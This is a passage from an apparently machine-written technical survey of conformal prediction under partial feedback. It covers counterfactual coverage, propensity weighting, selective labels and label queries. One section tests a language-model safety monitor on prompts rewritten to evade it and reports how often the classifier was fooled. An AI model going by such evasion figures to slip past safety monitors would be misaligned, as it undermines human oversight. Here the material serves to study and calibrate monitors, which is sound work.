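| Operate | 60 of 100 (60%) | 300 of 300 (100%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 80% |
| **Both** | 360 of 400 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | |

Among patients of the same severity, the action is chosen at random, so the 100 severe cases that waited are representative of all 400. If every patient had waited, the sets for waiting would have covered all 400 mild cases and 240 of the severe ones, which is 640 of 800, or 80%. Yet coverage on the chosen actions is exactly 90% overall, for each action and for each severity.

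For a rare action, the records alone put only very wide bounds on counterfactual coverage. If the hospital operates on 5% of patients and covers 90% of those outcomes, it has observed hits for 4.5% of all patients and misses for 0.5%. Without further assumptions, counterfactual coverage of operations could be anywhere from 4.5% to 99.5%.

### A gap that more data doesn't close

*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that receives a context on each round and produces a prediction set for every action. The system then draws one action, with probabilities that can depend on the context and on everything recorded so far, and observes that action's outcome.

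Their first theorem is that ACI's marginal guarantee holds with the same bound as before, whatever actions the system takes. But the proof uses only recorded hits and misses, so the bound doesn't limit misses among unobserved outcomes.

The second theorem shows that calibrating each action separately on its own recorded outcomes can still leave a permanent gap. Its construction has two equally common contexts and two actions. The system favours a different action in each context and takes it three quarters of the time. All outcomes are normally distributed with mean 5. The standard deviation of an action's outcomes is 1 in the context where the system favours it and r > 1 in the other. The score is the outcome's distance from 5.

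Let F(q) be the probability that a normal error with standard deviation 1 is no larger than q. A threshold q for one of the actions then covers

- ¾F(q) + ¼F(q/r) of its recorded outcomes;
- ½F(q) + ½F(q/r) of its outcomes over all rounds.

Coverage over all rounds is lower than coverage on the recorded outcomes by ¼[F(q) − F(q/r)]. With r = 2, a threshold of 2.10 covers 90% of the recorded outcomes, with 96% coverage in the favoured context and 71% in the other. The same threshold covers only 83.6% of outcomes over all rounds, where 90% coverage would take a threshold of about 2.61. More data does not close this gap, because it only brings the method's threshold closer to 2.10.

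The theorem itself covers values of r up to 1.25, where counterfactual coverage is 88%. It states that the expected gap for the worst action is at least

c·ρ − L·ε_T,

where c and L are positive constants and c depends on α. The coefficient ρ measures how much the choice of action changes the outcome distribution within a context. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two actions give to the same event. The tracking error ε_T is the average distance between the method's coverage of recorded outcomes and the target. A method that calibrates perfectly on its records has no tracking error, so the full gap remains.

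The gap in this construction appears only when the system's choice and the spread of an action's errors both depend on the context, and the action has one threshold for both contexts. The hospital could avoid sharing a threshold by calibrating each combination of severity and action separately, but with many contexts this brings back the problem of small cells.

A better score can bring coverage on each action closer to the target. In a simulation by Qiao and colleagues, ACI's coverage on the worst action was 28 percentage points from the target. Dividing each error by its true standard deviation reduced this gap to 0.7 points. With standard deviations estimated from past data, the gap was between 0.8 and 11.6 points, depending on the quality of the estimate.

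Qiao and colleagues note that the gap can arise even when ρ is zero. If severe cases are harder to predict under both treatments, and the hospital mostly waits in mild cases, a threshold fitted to the patients who waited will be too low for all patients together.

### Weighting the recorded misses

Lei and Candès (2020) solved the problem for a fixed dataset in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*. If there are no unrecorded confounders, the patients who waited differ from all patients only in their mix of contexts. Weighting each recorded case by one over its propensity restores the mix found among all patients. In the example, the 300 mild cases that waited get a weight of 4/3 each and the 100 severe ones a weight of 4, so each group counts as 400.

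Their method takes its threshold from the weighted scores. In a randomised trial, where the researchers set the propensities themselves, the method guarantees counterfactual coverage of at least 1−α however poor the prediction model is. When the weights are estimated, coverage can fall short by up to half the weights' average absolute error. *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026) similarly finds that, with more than two treatments, errors in the weights determine how far coverage can fall short, while the score mainly affects the size and shape of the sets.

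This line of work assumes a stable population. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) found that every study it reviewed treated the subjects as independent draws from one distribution. Qiao and colleagues drop that assumption in an online method called Propensity-Weighted Online Conformal Prediction (PW-OCP), which keeps a working miss level α_t(a) for each action. After each round it computes the signal

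Z_t(a) = 1/propensity if the system took action a and the set missed, and 0 otherwise,

and then applies ACI's update with this signal in place of the miss indicator:

α_{t+1}(a) = α_t(a) + γ(α − Z_t(a)).

The signal is unbiased. Suppose the system takes action a with probability π, the propensity, and the set for a would miss with probability μ. The system then takes a and records a miss with probability πμ. The signal is 1/π in that case and 0 otherwise, so its average is πμ/π = μ. This is the miss probability over all rounds with that context and history, whether or not the system takes a. The argument fails if a hidden factor makes misses more likely on the rounds when the system takes a.

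At a 90% target and a propensity of 5%, a recorded miss counts as 20 misses and lowers the working level by 19.9γ. Each round without a recorded miss raises it by 0.1γ. If the set misses 10% of the action's outcomes, a recorded miss occurs on average once in 200 rounds, and the 199 increases cancel the one decrease.

The threshold is still a quantile of the action's recorded scores, but the working level no longer settles at α. In the construction with r = 2, the correct threshold of 2.61 covers 94.6% of recorded outcomes, so the working level must settle near 5.4%. A correctly calibrated method can therefore look too cautious when judged on recorded outcomes.

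### The price of rare actions

As with ACI, adding up the updates shows that the average signal approaches α. But one weighted miss can move the working level by as much as γ/π_min, where π_min is the smallest propensity of any action in any context. There is therefore no fixed limit on how far the level can stray, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. With a step size proportional to √(π_min/T) and K actions, the coverage error of every action is at most

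C·[√(log(2K/δ)/(T·π_min)) + log(2K/δ)/(T·π_min)]

with probability at least 1−δ, where C is an unspecified constant. The main term has order 1/√(T·π_min), apart from the logarithm. The product T·π_min is the smallest number of times the system can expect to take any action. With 20,000 rounds and a minimum propensity of 0.5%, it is 100, which gives an error of about ten percentage points before constants and logarithms. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds or four times the minimum propensity.

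Qiao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method with useful thresholds can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. With at least four actions, the expected error of the worst action is at least a constant times the smaller of 1 and √(log K/(T·π_min)). Thresholds count as useful if, for a simple class of problems, they fall in a reasonable range on at least two thirds of rounds on average. This condition excludes randomly mixing full and empty sets, which needs no data.

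### Adding a model of the misses

Weighting fails if the propensities are wrong. The second method of Qiao and colleagues, DR-OCP, adds a model that predicts the probability μ̂ of a miss for each action. Its signal is μ̂ for an action the system didn't take, and

μ̂ + (miss − μ̂)/π̂

for the action it did take, where "miss" is 1 or 0 and π̂ is the estimated propensity. The prediction stands in for the outcomes nobody saw, and the weighted second term corrects the prediction's average error.

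The method is doubly robust, meaning that it needs only one of the two estimates to be right. The bias of the signal is

(μ̂ − μ)(π̂ − π)/π̂,

which is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose the true miss probability is 10% and the model predicts 15%, while the true propensity is 5% and the estimate is 6%. The bias is then 0.05 × 0.01/0.06, or 0.8 percentage points. Simple weighting amounts to setting μ̂ to zero, and its bias would be −1.7 points.

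If the propensities are exact, DR-OCP keeps the same guarantee even with a bad miss model. A reasonable miss model can make the signal less noisy, but the gain was small in most of the experiments.

### What the simulations found

The experiments used a 90% target, and most ran for 20,000 rounds. The baselines included ACI and Online COPP, which adapts the fixed-data method in *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) to online use. Online COPP takes a weighted quantile of each action's 500 most recent scores and has no working miss level. The table shows how many percentage points counterfactual coverage was from the target for the worst action.

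| Test | ACI | Online COPP | PW-OCP | DR-OCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 actions, different means | 25.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 actions, different noise | 23.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 actions | 41.8 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 2 actions, wrong propensities | 25.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 3.0 |
| Open Bandit, women's fashion | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Open Bandit, men's fashion | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Four US shares | 2.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

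ACI's gap in the first test follows from the set-up. In each context, one action's outcomes average zero and the other's average two. The score is the outcome's distance from zero, and the system nearly always takes the action that averages zero. A threshold that covers 90% of an action's recorded outcomes therefore covers about 91% of its outcomes in the context where the system usually takes it but only 39% in the other, for an average of 65%. The gap was largest with a minimum propensity of 0.1%, where ACI's nominal 90% sets covered only about 42% of the worst action's outcomes.

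In a test with five actions, ACI's recorded coverage was 90.0%, exactly the target, but its sets were only 72% as wide as those of an ideal method that saw every potential outcome. PW-OCP's sets had almost the ideal width, but their recorded coverage was 96.9%, so an auditor who looked only at recorded outcomes would have preferred ACI.

ACI's failure in that test depended on how the system chose an action, not on how often. The system chose three of the actions according to context, including one that it took on half of all rounds, and ACI missed the target by 19 to 22 points on those three. It took the other two only through random exploration, on 5% of rounds each, and there ACI was within one point. Randomly chosen rounds have the same mix of contexts as the whole sequence, so even a few of them are representative.

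Letting the prediction sets influence the choice of action isn't enough by itself to cause a gap either. In a simulation where the system favoured actions with narrower sets, ACI's gap was 0.8 points when all outcomes were equally noisy and 29 points when the noise depended on the context and action.

### When weighting buys little

The last three rows of the table use real data to some extent. Open Bandit contains records from a fashion retailer's recommendation system. Qiao and colleagues used them to estimate click rates for 15 items in four contexts, then simulated outcomes from those estimates. The share-price test covers 2,500 trading days, with a rule that tends to pick shares that have recently risen. ACI's gap was at most 2.5 points on all three. The gaps for PW-OCP and DR-OCP differed from ACI's by at most half a point, and Online COPP's was 1.5 to 2.7 points larger. The evidence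 for large gaps therefore comes from simulations with strong selection, and it doesn't show how common large gaps are in practice.

Online COPP did better than DR-OCP in some other tests with correct propensities. With ten actions and a minimum propensity of 1%, Online COPP's gap was 4.8 points and DR-OCP's was 9.9. Raising the minimum to 5% brought both gaps close to two points, but the extra exploration made the system's choices more than four times as costly. When outcomes arrived 1,000 rounds late, Online COPP's gap was 3.8 points and DR-OCP's was 13.7.

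PW-OCP also needs many rounds before all its sets are informative. In runs of 20,000 rounds, about 10% of its thresholds were infinite, so those sets contained every outcome or none. In runs of 150,000 rounds, fewer than 1% were infinite.

### What the correction cannot do without

Both weighted methods depend on correct propensities. In the fourth row of the table, Qiao and colleagues ran each method as if the system chose its actions with equal probability. Every recorded miss then got the same weight, which left the mix of contexts uncorrected. PW-OCP did no better than ACI. On the men's Open Bandit data, the same error raised PW-OCP's gap from 2.7 to 22.8 points, much worse than with no weighting.

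DR-OCP stayed within four points in both cases because its miss model corrected for the wrong propensities. When the miss model also treated ten different contexts as one, the gap was 31 points. Double robustness doesn't help if both estimates are bad, so a system should record the probability of each action when it acts.

Recorded probabilities still mislead if someone acts on information that isn't in the records. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) describes a hospital that gives a drug only to patients in critical condition but doesn't document the condition. Treated patients then die sooner than the whole population would if everyone took the drug, and the data don't show why. An automated system that uses only recorded inputs avoids this problem, but a doctor who overrides its choices can reintroduce it.

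Observational data can't show whether such a hidden factor exists, so Jin and colleagues assume that knowing it would change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. If the recorded propensity is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. With Γ = 2, the true odds could be between 1 to 8 and 1 to 2, which means a propensity between 11% and 33% and a weight between 3 and 9 instead of 5. Their method widens the sets to allow for all these possibilities, and coverage holds as long as Γ is large enough and the recorded propensities are correct.

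In data on a programme meant to improve students' attitudes to learning, evidence of an individual benefit at the 90% level would hold for 20% of students despite a hidden factor with Γ = 1.05, but for only 7% with Γ = 2.

Weighting requires exploration. If an action's propensity is zero in some context, the records contain no outcomes of that action there, and the intervals of Lei and Candès become infinite. Qiao and colleagues' guarantee excludes systems whose exploration dies out. This rules out many standard learning algorithms unless the operator forces them to keep trying every action.

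In *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding*, Vovk and Wang (2026) avoid propensities when there are only a few possible contexts, actions and outcomes. For a given action, they estimate how often an outcome such as death occurs in each context, then average these rates using the contexts' overall frequencies. If the hospital rules out death whenever a slightly inflated version of this estimate is at most 5%, the probability that it rules out death and the patient dies is at most 5%. The system can base its actions on past contexts and actions, but the proof doesn't cover systems that also learn from past outcomes, as most adaptive systems do.

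### Which coverage justifies acting?

Suppose a hospital has 90% counterfactual coverage for every treatment and uses the max-min rule, which picks the treatment whose set has the best worst case. Coverage for the chosen treatment can still fall below 90%. For example, the set for waiting might be wrongly optimistic for 10% of patients and the set for operating wrongly optimistic for a different 10%. Because the rule favors optimistic sets, it picks the wrong one for all of these patients, and the chosen set misses for 20%. With K actions that each have a miss rate of α, the miss rate for the chosen action can reach Kα, which is 100% for ten actions with 90% coverage each.

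*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* proposes a target that applies directly to the choice. If π(x) is the action that the max-min rule picks from the sets, policy-coupled coverage requires

P(Y(π(X)) is in the set for π(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The paper proves that no rule does better in the worst case than max-min for a cautious decision-maker who knows only the sets and this guarantee, and wants the highest utility certificate. It also proves that the best sets with this guarantee give certificates as high, on average, as the best policy chosen without prediction sets. Requiring coverage under every possible policy would be stricter, but it wouldn't lower the best achievable average.

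Calibration is again circular. The paper's method avoids this by first fixing the policy on separate data. It then calibrates only on past cases where the recorded action matches the policy's choice, weights each case by one over its propensity, and keeps the final sets in a form that still leads to the actions the policy chose. The guarantee assumes known propensities and independent cases from one population.

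In a test on 64,000 customers of an online shop, the decision was whether to send a marketing email and the outcome was whether the customer visited the website. The method's coverage was close to the target at every level tested. Its certificates were higher on average than those of RAC, the earlier method that uses one prediction set for all actions.

Part of this gain came from sending more emails at the higher allowed miss rates. For customers who got an email, the prediction set almost always contained only "visit", which has a high certificate. But policy-coupled coverage averages over both actions, so it could meet the target even if the sets often missed for the few customers who got an email. To rule this out, coverage would also have to meet the target within each chosen action.

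## What can be guaranteed for groups when many labels are never seen?

Most of the methods so far rely on seeing the true outcome whatever the system decides, but often the outcome is available only after certain decisions. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a hospital gets biopsy results only for the patients it chooses to test. These outcomes are called selective labels because the system's own decisions determine which ones are recorded.

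Learning theorists call a simple version of this problem apple tasting. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines it as a setting where a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the true label only after predicting 1. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) describes this as a special case of partial monitoring, a general theory of games in which the feedback may not show how well the player did.

For prediction sets, the feedback can range from every label to almost none.

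| Feedback | What the system learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The true label on every round | A courier records each delivery time |
| Semi-bandit | The label after a hit, and after a miss only that the set missed | A user picks the right document from a list or reports that it isn't there |
| Hit-or-miss | Only whether the set covered | A ride-sharing platform learns whether any driver it contacted took the trip |
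| On request | Nothing, unless it asks for the label instead of predicting | A chatbot's safety monitor passes some prompts to a person |

### When a miss hides the label

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study the case in the second row for independent draws from one population. A method that ignores its misses never records the highest scores, which are the ones it most needs. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.9. The recorded scores then stop at 0.9, and their 90% quantile is 0.81. If the method adopts 0.81 as its threshold, the 90% quantile of the next batch of recorded scores is 0.73.

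Their method, Semi-bandit Prediction Sets (SPS), starts by returning every label and only ever lowers its threshold. After a miss, it records the current threshold in place of the unknown score. This does no harm while the threshold is at or above the right one, because the method depends only on how many scores lie above the right threshold, not on how far above it they are.

To keep its threshold from falling too low, SPS adds a margin of √(ln T / t) to its estimate of the miss rate at round t. With 10,000 rounds and a 90% target, the margin is above 10 percentage points for the first 921 rounds, so SPS returns every label until then. The margin is still 3 points at the end, so its effective target is about 93%. The margin ensures that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, the threshold never falls below the right one and every round has at least a 90% chance of coverage. The regret grows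 roughly as √T for losses that change smoothly with the miss rate, which excludes the number of labels in the set because it can jump.

Ge and colleagues tested SPS on classifying ImageNet photographs, finding the right passage among 51 candidates, and setting reserve prices in simulated auctions based on eBay bids. SPS reached the 90% target in all three tasks and never used too low a threshold. A version of ACI that took its quantiles only from covered rounds missed the target each time. ACI's theorem holds however poor the quantiles are, so a shortfall beyond its bound would mean that this version didn't return every label when its working level fell below zero.

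The guarantee for SPS is marginal, but with independent data it extends to listed groups. The user can run one copy of SPS per group and give each case the largest threshold among its groups. If the resulting set misses the true label, that label's score is above all of these thresholds, so each group's copy records a miss. As before, the largest-threshold rule overcovers easy groups. The method is also slow for rare groups, because a copy planned for 1,000 rounds returns every label for the first 690.

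### Thresholds as arms of a bandit

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops the assumption of independent data. An adversary can choose each case after seeing the system's earlier actions. The paper treats each of K possible thresholds as an arm of a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only how that option turned out.

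The OCP-Unlock+ algorithm draws a threshold at random, favouring those that have done well but occasionally trying any of them. It also uses semi-bandit feedback to learn about the thresholds it didn't draw. If the prediction set contains the true label, the label is revealed and the algorithm can check every threshold; if not, all smaller sets would have missed the label too.

Each round has a loss of α(2−α) after a hit and 1 − α(1−α) after a miss, plus a small term that favours smaller sets. At a 90% target these are 0.19 and 0.91. The threshold that returns every label never misses, so it always loses 0.19 plus its size term. If the learner misses on a share m of rounds, its average loss is higher by 0.72m, apart from the size terms. The best fixed threshold does at least as well as returning every label, so

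m ≤ (average regret + average extra size penalty for returning every label) / 0.72.

Low regret therefore means few misses. Yang and colleagues instead bound m − α by the average regret plus a correction, but one part of that correction equals m − α itself, so their inequality doesn't limit the miss rate. The direct comparison does limit it. However, the size penalty has to shrink as the sequence grows, and if both it and the average regret tend to zero, the miss rate also tends to zero instead of α. The sets would then be larger than the user asked for.

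The bound is also loose for runs of realistic length. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues used 200 thresholds, 50,000 rounds and an 85% target. With these settings, one term of their regret bound alone would allow a miss rate of 60%. Their method's actual coverage approached the target, even when they changed the score function over time. SPS adapted badly, and its miss rate kept falling. On the aircraft-wing noise measurements, with 20 thresholds and a 90% target, OCP-Unlock+ covered more than 90% and used larger sets than MVP.

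The guarantee is marginal, and the algorithm doesn't use the input when it draws a threshold. Yang and colleagues leave an input-dependent version to future work.

### Only a hit or a miss

Long-run coverage on arbitrary data doesn't require seeing any labels. The version of ACI that moves its threshold directly needs only feedback on whether each set covered the true label, but it doesn't control how large the sets are.

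Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, add that control. In their ride-sharing example, a platform chooses among n rules for deciding which drivers to contact. Contacting more drivers makes a match more likely but annoys more people. After each request, the platform learns only the cost of the rule it used and whether it led to a match.

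The method keeps a penalty λ for failure, which rises after a failure and falls after a success, as in ACI. It picks the rule with the lowest estimated cost minus λ times the estimated chance of success. Standard bandit methods would stop λ at a fixed limit, but this discards part of the running count of excess failures, and the proof of long-run coverage depends on the whole count. Gollapudi and colleagues change the action instead of limiting λ. The platform contacts everyone if λ gets too high, and no one if λ falls to zero or below.

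The success rate approaches the target on any sequence, with an error of order 1/√T. If requests are independent draws from one population, the total cost exceeds that of the best valid policy by about √(nT), up to logarithms. When the policy chooses a threshold, the excess is about T^{2/3} if the expected cost changes gradually with the threshold. The coverage guarantee is again marginal.

Wang and Qiao (2024), in *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback*, guarantee coverage within subgroups, but only those defined by the true class. The system guesses one label and receives feedback only on whether that guess was right. They compare this to a doctor who can order one test at a time. A negative result rules out one disease but doesn't show which disease the patient has.

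Bandit Class-specific Conformal Prediction (BCCP) keeps a separate threshold for each class. It updates a class's threshold only after correctly guessing that class, and divides the step by the probability of that guess. On average, the update is the same as if every label were seen. The data must be independent draws, and every class must always have some minimum chance of being guessed.

In tests on three image collections with 10 or 20 classes, coverage approached the 95% target in every class, and the sets became smaller over time. The theorem guarantees much less for rare classes. If the guesses follow the true label probabilities and the step is of order 1/√T, the coverage error over T rounds for a class with T_k cases is at most of order √T/T_k. For a class with 1,000 cases in a million rounds, this bound is of order 1, which is too loose to exclude any level of coverage.

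BCCP appears to be the only method designed for partial feedback with a subgroup guarantee, and its classes don't overlap. No such method seems to exist for overlapping groups or for multivalid coverage. However, some of the group methods described earlier can work without labels.

### Which group methods need the score?

In Ramalingam and colleagues' online prediction setting, the learner sees the true label's score after each round. But their method, GCACI, uses the score only to check whether the prediction set contained that label, and so does POGO.

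The same is true of MVP, because it updates only the running totals for the bucket it has just used.

| Method | What it needs to learn | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| GCACI and POGO | Whether each set covered | Coverage in each group |
| MVP | Whether each set covered | Coverage for each pair of group and bucket |
| Separate split conformal thresholds | Every calibration score | Coverage in each group, without overlaps |
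| Additive fit and conditional calibration | Every calibration score | Coverage in each group |

Group-conditional and even multivalid coverage are therefore possible with hit-or-miss feedback on adversarial data, under the same conditions as before. Semi-bandit feedback gives more information, so the guarantees also hold in that setting. The developer still needs labels to retrain the underlying model.

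Yang and colleagues treat MVP as a benchmark with full feedback and attribute its smaller prediction sets to the extra information. But MVP's rule doesn't use that information, so its sets are more likely smaller because OCP-Unlock+ has to keep trying different thresholds.

### When the decision hides the outcome

A rejected loan application produces neither a hit nor a miss. Suppose a lender runs GCACI with young applicants as a group and a 90% target. Of 1,000 young applicants, it approves 300 and rejects 700. The lender can handle the 700 missing outcomes in three ways.

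- If it skips them, the guarantee applies only to approved young applicants. With 270 hits among the 300, coverage for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 27% to 97%.
- If it counts them as hits, the method can reach its target with 100 misses among the 300 approved applicants, so their coverage falls to 67%.
- If it counts them as misses, the recorded miss rate is at least 70%, and the group's sets widen until they contain both "repays" and "defaults". A lender that approves only applicants whose set rules out default would then approve nobody in the group, and would never see another outcome from it.

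A better update rule can't solve this, because the same records are consistent with both good and bad coverage among the rejected applicants. The lender could approve a few of them at random and apply the propensity weights from the previous section, or get their outcomes in some other way.

### Predicting or asking

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that, on each round, either returns a prediction set or requests the true label, but not both. It therefore gets no feedback on the sets it returns. The paper's example is a cheap safety monitor for a language model, which can judge a prompt itself or pass it to a person or a stronger model.

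The method, Online Conformal Prediction with Queries (OCPQ), asks with a fixed probability ε. On the other rounds it draws a threshold τ between 0 and 1 from a finite list M, favouring those with high estimated rewards. The reward is 1 − τ(1−β) if the set covers and 0 if it misses, where β is the coverage level the user wants. Asking earns 0, but it reveals what every threshold would have earned. If a threshold's reward on a round would be R, its running total rises by

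- 1 − (1−R)/ε, if the system asks;
- 1, if it doesn't.

The average is (1−ε) + ε − (1−R) = R, so the totals are unbiased even though most rounds reveal nothing.

Returning every label earns β on every round, so the best fixed threshold earns at least βT. The learner earns at most 1 on a round it covers and nothing otherwise, so it must cover at least βT minus its regret. Asking more often costs more rounds but gives better estimates, and the two effects balance when ε = T^(−1/3). The expected coverage is then at least

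β − (2√(ln|M|) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where |M| is the number of thresholds and a round spent asking counts as a miss. This holds for any sequence fixed in advance. It doesn't hold against an opponent who reacts to the system's choices. Skalse and colleagues also show that no algorithm can have worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T^(2/3) in this game, unless β = 1, when returning every label is already optimal.

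They tested OCPQ on prompts labelled as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was right on 79% of ordinary prompts and 59% of prompts rewritten to evade it. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, OCPQ covered 72% of the 6,404 rewritten prompts, where the theorem guarantees only about 48%. Its prediction sets contained three labels on average. ACI reached the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets, but it used every true label, while OCPQ queried only about 5% of them.

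### Ten labels for a rare group

Over a million rounds, a query rate of T^(−1/3) is 1%, which gives about 10,000 labels. With six thresholds, the guaranteed coverage is within 3.7 points of β. But a group that makes up 0.1% of cases has only 1,000 rounds and gets about ten of the labels. OCPQ's guarantee is marginal and its thresholds don't depend on the input, so it could miss every case in this group and lower overall coverage by just 0.1 points.

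Ten labels provide little information about the group's coverage. If the true coverage is 80% instead of 90%, there is still an 11% chance of seeing no misses in ten cases. Calibrating a separate threshold on the ten scores with a 90% target sets it to the largest score, and coverage then falls below 80% in about one in nine samples of ten.

A separate copy of OCPQ for the group would query at a rate of 1,000^(−1/3), or 10%, and get about 100 labels. Its guarantee would still allow a shortfall of 37 points. If the population consisted of 1,000 such groups, the copies would need 100,000 labels altogether.

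For independent data, *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a simple bound on a group's error under the additive fit. The bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so with the same labels, the bound for a group that makes up 0.1% of the population is 1,000 times the bound for the whole population.

### Sampling labels by group

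Each case's groups are known before the system decides whether to request its label, so the system can request labels more often in rare groups. A group method can then update its parameters only on queried rounds, after checking whether the set it would have returned contains the label. If queries are random and every round in a group is equally likely to be queried, coverage on the group's other rounds differs from coverage on the queried ones only by sampling error.

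The next table shows what this gains for the group with 1,000 cases, assuming 10,000 queries in total, 20 groups, a 90% target and scores between 0 and 1.

| Query rate in the group | Labels | Standard error of measured coverage | POGO's bound on the queried rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.5 points | Over 100 points |
| 10% | 100 | 3.0 points | 35 points |
| 50% | 500 | 1.3 points | 11 points |

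Overlapping groups complicate this. If the system requests labels for half of all women over 60 but only 1% of other women, most of the labels for women come from the older group. To measure or control coverage for all women, the system has to weight each label by one over its query rate.

Skalse and colleagues prove that uneven querying doesn't improve their worst-case guarantee. If q_t is the probability of asking on round t and η is the learning rate, their bound on expected regret is the average value of

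ln|M|/η + Σq_t + η·Σ(1/q_t).

For a given total number of queries, the last sum is smallest when every q_t is the same. Querying less often on some rounds makes the estimates from those rounds noisier, and an adversary can put the important cases in those rounds. This result is about the upper bound, so it doesn't prove that every uneven strategy does worse. Skalse and colleagues expect uneven querying to help in practice when the sequence has a pattern to exploit.

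Their result also concerns regret over the whole sequence, to which a rare group contributes almost nothing. Increasing the group's labels from ten to 100, while keeping the total at 10,000, raises the last sum by only 0.8%, so the overall guarantee hardly changes. OCPQ would make little use of the extra labels because it treats all inputs alike. They help only if the group has its own parameter or threshold.

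The extra queries also replace predictions, so at a 50% query rate, half of the group's cases go to a person instead of getting a prediction set. A hospital may want that anyway for suspected sepsis patients, but the person must be able to find out the true label. A loan officer who takes over an application, for example, still doesn't know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.
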